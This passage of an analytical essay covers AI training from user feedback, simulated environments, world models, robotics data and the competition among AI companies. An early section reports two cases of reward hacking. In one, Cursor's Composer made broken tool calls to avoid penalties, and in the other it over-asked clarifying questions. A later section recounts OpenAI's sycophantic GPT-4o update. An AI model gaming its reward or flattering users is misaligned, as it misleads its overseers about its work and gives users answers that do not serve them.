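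| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the group sizes. If 50% of edits originally stayed in the code and the increase is relative, the new rate would be about 51.1%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 31,000 users in each group. A successful application company could run a test of that size.

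These gains are useful for a product, but they don't show that frontier capability has improved. Programmers keep faulty edits when they don't notice the faults. They might complain less because the code is better or because the model's manner is more pleasant, and a shorter wait doesn't measure how difficult the work is. To show that real-time RL had advanced the frontier, Cursor would need evidence that this training let Composer do tasks no earlier system could.

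### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer twice learned to improve its reward without helping anyone. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call earned 0 because Cursor threw the example away, so the model did better by breaking the call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

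The second hack looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Programmers sometimes want that, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

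Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be caught in live use, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while users complain when it doesn't do the work. They treat each hack as a bug report. This works for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole might not be discovered for a year.

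On longer tasks, where an agent works alone for several hours, the programmer will give feedback less often but will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit. Cursor expects these judgements to be clearer and is adapting its training to them. That would bring its method closer to the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton advocate, though the reward would still depend on how well the programmer can judge the result.

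### The GPT-4o update that people liked too much

Users of a general chatbot often have less to check an answer against than programmers do. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them separately hadn't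 revealed the problem.

The finished update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it trusted the users over the experts.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have changed the decision. If people liked the new model, a larger sample would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI lacked a measure of whether the answers were good for the people who liked them.

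But wide use did help to expose the fault. OpenAI studied early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and with that many, someone will soon run into almost any fault. The episode suggests that users are better at revealing failures than at setting the direction of training. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems like this even when the A/B tests look good.

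### What votes on a public website were worth

Developers can also get feedback from other organisations' users. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site estimates a strength *π* for each model, such that model A beats model B with probability *π*ₐ/(*π*ₐ + *π*ᵦ). A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two-thirds of the votes.

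Early last year, this ranking strongly influenced the press and the industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of 2 million comparisons to investigate who benefited from it. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Companies that served their own models to the site saw every prompt those models received. A developer whose model ran on someone else's computers often had to rely on public data or ask for a 20% share.

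To find out what the data was worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 7 billion parameters. The versions differed only in how much of their fine-tuning data came from the Arena. The team then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
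|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against a fixed opponent, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. Part of the reason may be that prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with December's prompts had already seen some of January's.

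However, fine-tuning on conversations could improve a model's explanations or code without adding to its knowledge, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test, might miss that. An AI judge decided the ArenaHard results, so part of the gain may come from a style the judge favours. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The experiment still clearly shows that a model can improve greatly with one group of users while another measure of its ability stays the same.

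Large developers had a further advantage because they could test many private variants on the site and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The formula that Wang and colleagues used for teams of agents implies that the highest of 27 scores will typically be about two standard deviations above the average, even if all the variants are equally good. Publishing only the highest score therefore improves a company's ranking but may not improve its model.

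*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. That is probably a little too harsh, because voters can check some answers, such as the solution to a puzzle. But a voter who reads two answers and clicks on one can't assess a month of accounts or a proof that takes an expert a week to read.

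### When customer data protects the leader

If user data improves a product, the company with the most users may attract even more of them and get further ahead. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when this happens. Their model has two companies, an incumbent that already has customers and an entrant. Each offers a product with a basic value *s*, plus an extra value *f*(*N*) that depends on how many periods' worth of customers it has already served. The value of everything a company will learn if it keeps winning, averaged over the future, is

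*L* = (1 − *δ*) × (*f*(*N*) + *δf*(*N* + 1) + *δ*²*f*(*N* + 2) + …)

where *δ* is how much next year counts compared with this year. The entrant takes the market if its *s* + *L* is at least as high as the incumbent's.

Suppose a coding tool has learned all it can from its customers, which adds $100 a year to its value for each of them. A rival has an equally good basic product but no data. If the rival won the customers, its learning would add nothing in the first year, $70 in the second and $140 a year from then on. With *δ* = 0.9, the incumbent's *L* is $100 and the rival's is about $120, so the rival wins. It can afford to sell very cheaply at first because it will earn the money back later. With *δ* = 0.5, later benefits count for much less, so the rival's *L* falls to about $53 and the incumbent keeps the market.

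Now suppose the rival can't learn more than the incumbent did, and its learning is worth $0 in the first year, $50 in the second and $100 a year after that. With *δ* = 0.9, its *L* is $85.50. It can still win, but only if its basic product is worth at least $14.50 a year more than the incumbent's. An application company could gain this advantage by switching to a better base model.

The result depends on prices. Hagiu and Wright point out that if both products had to be free, customers would compare only what they get today. The rival in the first example would then lose, because it couldn't pay people to use a worse product for two years. This may help companies that already run popular free chatbots, although a rival can offer something similar to a discount by giving away more use of an expensive model.

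The benefit of having many users also depends on whether a product learns *across users* or *within users*. Google Maps learns across users, because one driver's delay improves the prediction for everyone on that road. A smart thermostat mostly learns within users, since one family's preferred bedroom temperature doesn't help the neighbours. Within-user learning, such as an assistant remembering a person's projects, makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't attract new ones. Only across-user learning could advance AI more generally. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, think a company is hardest to displace when it has both kinds.

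In that article, they also list reasons why customer data often protects a leader less than people expect. Rivals may be able to copy the improvement or buy similar data elsewhere, the benefit of more data may level off early, and old data may lose its value. Cursor's method suggests that some of the data used to train language models loses value very quickly, because feedback is most useful for training the version that produced it. A company that relied on such feedback would be protected much more by its current customers than by the data it had stored. Hard tasks collected from users should keep their value for longer.

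The company with the most users has an advantage in finding rare failures. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data but need far more to reach 99.99%, and those last few points determine whether people can trust it with their lives. Small error rates also matter for agents that work alone for hours, so a company with many users could keep finding valuable failures long after its average score had stopped improving.

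This theory is about who wins customers, not about frontier AI. It also assumes that one company sells to everybody and that both companies know exactly how fast they will learn. ICLE, a policy centre that is sceptical of regulation, calls the evidence for such data effects scant, and *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that newcomers to generative AI can get training data from open sources or buy it. Neither argument settles whether live feedback, which newcomers can't easily buy, gives established companies an advantage.

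### Who has the users

Most people who use AI assistants directly use ones run by model developers. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's assistant has more than a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

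Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat. These companies don't all count the same thing, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is far too large for that to explain it. Anthropic's models match or beat OpenAI's in the general rankings, so the number of users doesn't determine who leads. The kind of use may matter more. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion last quarter, against about $10 billion a quarter for OpenAI, so its average customer probably uses its models for much more paid work.

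Consumer platforms reach even more people, but mostly for other purposes. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in August, had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Muse's computing needs will slow its expansion to other countries, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Meta also trains its own models, so unlike Apple, it isn't an outsider.

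A platform's existing data may not be the kind an agent needs. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Asked whether Google's calendars and mailboxes were a threat, he said Google had no useful data because nobody in those emails was negotiating with a software agent. Regulation can also limit how platforms use their data. In *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, Ribera Martínez (2026) criticises rules that ban companies from combining data across their services, arguing that these rules conflict with how language models work.

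Specialist applications have far fewer users, but they may not need billions. The precision of a test grows with the square root of its size, so a company with a thousand times as many users can detect changes only about 32 times smaller. A few hundred thousand programmers are enough to detect a half-point change, and what happens to their code afterwards is better evidence than a thumbs-up. This kind of feedback is the most promising contribution an application company could make. Model developers want it too, and xAI, for example, used Cursor's data for Grok 4.5.

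## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real tasks

Live users give feedback slowly and tolerate few mistakes. In a simulation, an agent can attempt a task thousands of times in parallel, and its mistakes harm nobody. But this practice is useful only if it improves the agent's performance on real tasks.

Roboticists call the difference between performance in simulation and performance in the real setting the *sim-to-real gap*. *Transfer* is the improvement in the real setting that comes from practising in simulation. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up 40% of real parcels on the first try. After a month of simulated practice, it picks up 95% of simulated parcels and 65% of real ones. The simulation is good for training the robot, because practice raised its real performance by 25 points, but the 30-point gap makes it a poor test of how well the robot handles real parcels.

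### Practising on software

Software is the easiest thing to simulate, because the training environment can run the same programs as a real computer. Jackson and colleagues give this as one reason why RL works so well for coding, and contrast coding with robotics. If a bug fix passes its tests in a container, it will usually pass them on the programmer's machine.

It is less certain that practice on some tasks helps with others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most studies of RL for agents test them on tasks and tools similar to those in training. A large gain in such a study is weak evidence of how the agent would do in an unfamiliar job.

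*Agent World Model* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which agents trained only in 1,000 automatically generated environments also did well on three benchmarks from elsewhere. Each environment is based on an everyday situation and is a working program with a database behind it. If an agent cancels a hotel booking, the program changes the database, and the grader can check the entry. When a language model simulates the booking system instead, it may list the cancelled booking again ten steps later. The code comes from Snowflake, a cloud database company that isn't known for frontier models.

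*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses fixed rules, rather than people or language models, to generate fictional universes. Agents learn to answer questions by searching documents about these universes. The universes share no facts, names or documents with real benchmarks, so an agent can't improve its real results by memorising what it reads and can only carry over a way of searching. The training still transferred to searches about the real world.

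Search skills should carry over relatively well, though, because following a clue from one document to the next is much the same skill in an invented encyclopedia as in a real one. Accounting is harder to learn this way because it requires knowledge of actual tax rules, which an invented universe doesn't contain.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two properties of a training environment that are associated with better results in unfamiliar fields. The first is how much information the agent has to process at each point, so an inbox with 200 messages should teach more than one with three. The second is how much planning the task needs, which the paper estimates from how often an untrained agent reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. The paper also recommends making small random changes to the environment.

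Neither property is the same as realism. If the finding holds up, a developer who wants to train an agent in general skills may not need a very faithful copy of Slack, which costs around $300,000. An agent that will work in Slack may still need one, because agents can do much worse with unfamiliar tools.

This weakens the position of companies that sell environments. Generating worlds from rules costs nothing, according to *PhantomEnvironments*, and a database company could build a thousand working applications automatically. Sellers will probably keep an advantage in tasks that need an expert to write them or judge the results.

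### Simulated customers are too easy to please

Many jobs involve another person, so developers often have a language model play the customer. Cursor finds programmers harder to simulate than their computers. An engineer can copy a programmer's files, run the same command on both machines and compare the results, but no file records how patient the programmer is, what she forgot to mention or which ideas she will abandon after seeing the first attempt. A model playing the programmer has to invent these details, and it will get some of them wrong.

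Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the error from simulating users on τ-bench, a test of customer service for an airline and a shop. With the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same 165 tasks, they compared 31 models playing the customer with 451 people who had the same instructions.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators with the highest success rate therefore understated the agent's failure rate by almost two-fifths, at 22.2% compared with 36.4% with people.

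The conversations show why. This table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of customer:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The last column applies the formula that Zhou and colleagues use for each kind of behaviour, where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate:

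match = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Identical rates score 100. The politeness rates of 49.0 and 15.3 score 47.6 (100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3)). The simulators also give details upfront that a real customer would give only when asked, and they complain less when the agent makes a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues average scores for four such groups of behaviours with measures of how closely the agent's success rates match those with people and how closely the simulator's ratings match human ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers, and neither were four models specially trained to imitate people, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator less realistic overall, because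 some behaviours moved closer to people's while others moved further away.

The automatic grader disagreed with people too. Participants gave a success rating to 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and rated 33% of those it passed as failures or only partial successes. The participants weren't always right, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly. Still, a developer who used the grader's results as training rewards would often reinforce conversations that left customers dissatisfied.

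Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always did. With people in the United States, the average success rate was 45.2%, close to the simulated average of 50%. But the simulated rates were far too high for some tasks and far too low for others. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, and with 30.8% on tasks it had always failed in simulation.

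Task selection may explain part of the second difference. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times to find its difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of about 9 points is as large as many of the gains developers announce for new agents. Success also varied among real customers, from 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent that practises with one polite, articulate simulator won't encounter this variety.

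Simulated customers are useful for quick comparisons and finding obvious faults, but they can't yet replace people. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to coding, where the user often says less and the software can check more. They suggest training simulators on a separate collection of human conversations. Companies that run customer service or popular agents already have such conversations, so for this kind of simulation, having users matters more than having a stronger model.

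### How an agent practises inside a world model

Engineers can write a program that simulates a booking system, but simulating a kitchen is much harder because the program would need rules for everything that can happen there, including spills and slippery plates. A world model learns such rules from video instead.

Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, is a clear example of how this works. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, taught it to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and make tools. It learned in four steps:

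1. *Compress the video.* A network learns to turn each frame into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the picture from them.
2. *Predict what happens next.* A second network learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. Most of the video can lack a record of which keys the player pressed.
3. *Copy the players.* Hafner and colleagues then train this network to predict what a player would do when pursuing a given task and what reward would follow.
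4. *Practise.* The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the result, and the network's own reward estimate scores it. RL makes the better actions more likely. The game itself isn't running.

Each practice run starts from a moment in a real recording and covers only part of a game, so Dreamer 4 also estimates the rewards that would come after the run ends. It multiplies a reward by 0.997 for each step before it arrives, so a reward 333 steps away counts for about 37% of its value and one 20,000 steps away for practically nothing.

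Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so nearer goals, such as making a better pickaxe, have to guide the practice. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the actual game during training, and it used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings. Its skills did carry over to the real game, but this is a narrow case of transfer because the world model was trained on recordings of the same game used in the test. Obtaining some diamonds also doesn't show that the agent can obtain them reliably.

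Its predecessor had found diamonds by playing the game itself for up to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). If 20,000 steps take 20 minutes, that is about 70 days of continuous play. A computer can save time by running many games at once. A robot that practised this way would wear out its joints and break many of the objects it handled, so learning from recordings would be much more valuable in robotics than in games.

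### From familiar games to unfamiliar worlds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tests whether the skills of another Google DeepMind agent, also called SIMA 2, carry over to worlds it hasn't seen. The team built the agent by training a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing games, including seven commercial games that Google had licensed for the purpose. They also trained it with RL on tasks that people had suggested while exploring the games. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

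SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games it had trained on, and came close to human players. The comparison with people slightly favours the agent, because they had to meet the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. The agent was still clearly weaker at combat and gathering resources.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in games kept out of its training. Minecraft is an imperfect test of unfamiliar worlds because Gemini was trained on a great deal of text about it. ASKA, a Viking survival game released in an early version in 2024, is a better one. Google DeepMind reports that the agent adapted well to new games. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called the work an interesting result because earlier attempts to train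 one system on many games hadn't succeeded. He was open-minded about its value for robots and said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games."

Commercial games are limited in number, but a world model can generate as many worlds as its owner can afford to run. Genie 3 generates worlds from text prompts, and they stay consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, while Gemini created the tasks and scored the attempts. The practice improved SIMA 2's results on most of the tasks that the SIMA Team had held back for testing, which were set in natural landscapes.

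This arrangement is attractive for Google because it supplies the simulated world, the agent, and the systems that teach and assess the agent. It also calls for caution, because Genie 3 generated both the practice cities and the test landscapes, so the experiment shows transfer only from one simulation to another. If Genie 3 consistently makes objects too light or floors too grippy, the agent will do well in both simulations but badly on a real street.

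Genie 4, which Google released to a small group of testers in October 2026, improves the physics and adds sound and more natural human movement. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google's earlier figure of a "few minutes" for Genie 3 seems to have been a looser measure. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a Minecraft diamond, ten times Genie 4's limit. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* listed other limits of the older model, including restricted actions and unreliable scenes with several agents.

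Google has begun to connect Genie 4 to robots. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon split a task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them before any robot tried them. The experiment shows how a robot could rehearse a task, but it doesn't measure how much the rehearsal helps. The article also reports that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adopted Genie 3 in February to build a driving simulator.

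### Robots that learn from other robots

Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, relies mainly on recordings of physical robots. Its model π0.7, from April 2026, combines Google's open-weight Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters, with a smaller network that produces the robot's movements. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the training data also include how fast and how well each recorded attempt went. This lets the company use clumsy or failed attempts. A small world model also helps by generating an image of what the next stage of the task should look like.

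Training on real recordings avoids the differences between simulated and real shirts, but a skill recorded on one robot may still not carry over to another. Physical Intelligence tested this kind of transfer on a two-armed industrial robot for which it had no shirt-folding data. The robot succeeded in folding T-shirts 80% of the time. The company says experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with the same machine.

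A second experiment is harder to interpret. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot succeeded 5% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when a person talked it through the steps, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). Physical Intelligence, the company behind the robot, found only two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer. However, the public data it also used included a different robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which The Decoder considers very close to the test. The company admits that with so much training data, nobody can be sure which tasks are new. Robotics also lacks widely accepted benchmarks, so outsiders can't easily check such claims.

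The jump from 5% to 95% suggests that the robot already had most of the movements it needed and mainly lacked a plan. Large language models are good at planning, so a frontier model might be able to give the instructions that the person gave, as Gemini did in the Genie 4 experiment.

Choosing between simulated and real data is largely a choice between quantity and accuracy. An operator who records one robot demonstration every two minutes for eight hours a day would produce 240 a day. Medal, a service for sharing video game clips, expects about 3 billion uploads a year, or 8 million a day. Recording as many demonstrations would take about 34,000 robots. But game controller inputs contain no information about weight, friction or how tightly to hold an egg, so many of the clips may be much less useful to a robot than one good recording from a kitchen. Mixing the two is a sensible compromise,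 with games and generated worlds used to teach navigation and planning, and real machines used to teach touch.

### Who holds the recordings and the machines

The company that owns Medal's clips is trying to become a leader itself. Medal's sister company, General Intuition, trains agents on the clips. Medal has more than 17 million monthly players, and investors valued General Intuition at $6.2 billion in September, up from $2.3 billion in January, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). OpenAI had earlier offered $500 million for the gameplay data, but the offer was rejected, according to Dina's *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (2026).

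General Intuition's game clips come with a record of the player's actions, which ordinary online videos lack. Pim de Witte, the chief executive, argues that playing a game and operating a robot remotely both consist of watching a picture and moving a controller. He says that a model trained on the clips can also act in the real world (quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026)). He is describing his own company's product, and a success rate on physical robots would be much better evidence.

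Dreamer 4 suggests that this data advantage may not last. It needed recorded actions for only a small part of its training video and learned most of what it knew from the rest. If that also works outside Minecraft, Google could train models on ordinary videos and pay people to record the few actions it needs. But OpenAI's offer suggests that the company didn't think the substitutes were good enough yet.

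Game studios have less influence, because Google trained SIMA 2 on seven commercial games and could probably replace any one of them. Companies that build simulated worlds are in a stronger position if their worlds last. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, sells Marble, which turns source material into 3D worlds that customers can download and keep. AMD has agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares and expects to complete the deal by the end of this year (CNA, *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*). Nvidia had also invested in World Labs and has its own family of open-source world models, Cosmos (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). The carmaker Rivian bought the simulation company Third Dimension to test self-driving software. LeCun's AMI Labs hopes to get its data from factories and biomedical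 firms.

Owners of robots and vehicles hold the data that is hardest to replace. Physical Intelligence now has a service in which companies upload recordings from their own robots, adapt its latest models to those recordings and run the adapted models over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that these partnerships also let the company check how its models perform across many kinds of hardware and industries. Each customer needs less data of its own because it starts from a model that can already handle objects.

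Others can build on the company's older models, whose parameters are public. Multiverse Computing made one of them 60% smaller, so it runs on a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, Multiverse says the smaller version scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces robotics benchmark, compared with 20.5% for the original.

### Whether outsiders could lead in physical skills

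Model developers produced many of the strongest results so far. Google DeepMind built Dreamer 4, SIMA 2, Genie and Gemini Robotics 2.5, which sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz. Even π0.7 contains a Google model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the Financial Times reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot are now also moving into robotics. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well on RoboDojo, but with a simulated robot, so the score doesn't show how well Claude would control a real one.

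Organisations other than language model developers still have a better chance of driving advances in robotics than in coding or mathematics. No downloadable dataset records how much force it takes to open every kind of drawer, so a company that wants this data has to put machines in many different places. Adding chips doesn't make a real robot complete a task such as folding a shirt any faster. The models are also small enough for a well-funded start-up to train. π0.7 has fewer than 5 billion parameters, about one-eightieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

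The same conditions make the business slow. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October while it had no revenue. The company itself says that real-world uses of robots "are not easy." Google can pay for years of such work from its other businesses and can partner with factory owners, as it did with Mercedes-Benz.

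A company that doesn't develop language models is most likely to lead in controlling robots' movements, because this depends on data from many real machines. A language model developer may still provide the planning. A robot that could cook a meal from a single request would then need both the movement control and the planning, and the robots' owner could switch to a different planner more easily than the developer could replace the fleet.

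## Whether outside companies can stay independent of model developers

A software company has less protection than the owner of a robot fleet because it often buys its models from a company that competes for the same customers. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, tried to end its dependence on such suppliers by training its own models. Less than a year after Cursor released the first one, it belonged to SpaceX, which had become a model developer by absorbing Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026.

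### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor sold access to other companies' models long before it had one of its own, as The Batch, a weekly AI newsletter, recalls in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It released Composer, its first model for coding agents, in late 2025. Composer 1.5 then used more than 20 times as much RL, and Composer 2 followed in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company made it:

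1. *Choosing a base.* Cursor tested candidate base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing values. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.
2. *Continued pretraining.* The model learned to predict a large amount of new text, most of it code. Cursor spent most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, then moved to passages of up to 256,000 and finished with worked examples of coding tasks.
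3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model attempted coding tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions, with the tools it would have in the product. Besides correct code, Cursor rewarded good style and clear communication, and it penalised long attempts. Each extra step cost less on a long task than on a short one, so the model learned to be quick with easy requests and patient with hard ones.

This table gives the scores in per cent. Figures in brackets are the ones that the models' own developers reported:

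| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

How much Cursor improved on Moonshot's Kimi when it built Composer 2 depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work, Composer 2 scores 25.3 points higher than Kimi. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs, it scores 8.6 points higher when Kimi runs in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. Composer 2 was trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi wasn't, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with those tools.

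Cursor can reasonably defend its benchmark, because the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7–10 in public code-repair benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. A model that does well on it may be more useful to a programmer than its scores on the public benchmarks suggest.

Composer 2's training also seems to have given the model new abilities, rather than just making it more consistent. During training, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in several attempts rose along with its average score. Some researchers think RL mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, but if that were its only effect, this share would have stayed about the same.

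Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi K2.5, came within a few points of the frontier on one index of coding agents. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 in tests by Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65) at high reasoning settings. It ranked first on one of the index's three tests, a set of hard software repairs, and beat both rivals when they ran in Cursor's harness. Composer cost $0.44 a task in its fast mode, about a ninth of the $4.14 that Claude cost at its highest setting.

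It still relied on other companies at almost every stage. Moonshot had pretrained the base model, Nvidia had made the chips, and Fireworks AI ran the model during training.

### Why Cursor joined SpaceX

In April 2026, Cursor announced that it would train models in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. It said it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and that each increase in compute had produced a meaningfully more capable model.

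The scores in the table only loosely fit that claim. Using over 20 times as much RL raised the CursorBench score by 6.2 points. Composer 2, which used continued pretraining and a revised RL process, raised it by another 17.1, so the training method seems to have mattered as well as the amount of compute. Cursor also had an incentive to emphasise compute, because it was announcing a partner that had plenty of it.

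Through the partnership, SpaceX gained Cursor as a customer. It also gained the right to either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to a SpaceX statement quoted by The American Bazaar (2026). The second option would have left Cursor independent and very well funded, but the choice was SpaceX's.

SpaceX announced in June, days after its stock market debut, that it would buy Cursor. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. The purchase closed on 14 August, and SpaceX paid in shares, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX then merged the two companies' product and model teams.

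### What Grok 4.5 shows about data and compute

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July, before the purchase closed. Cursor says the model's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how programmers and agents work with code and software tools. Composer's real-time RL used much less customer data, learning from billions of tokens in each cycle.

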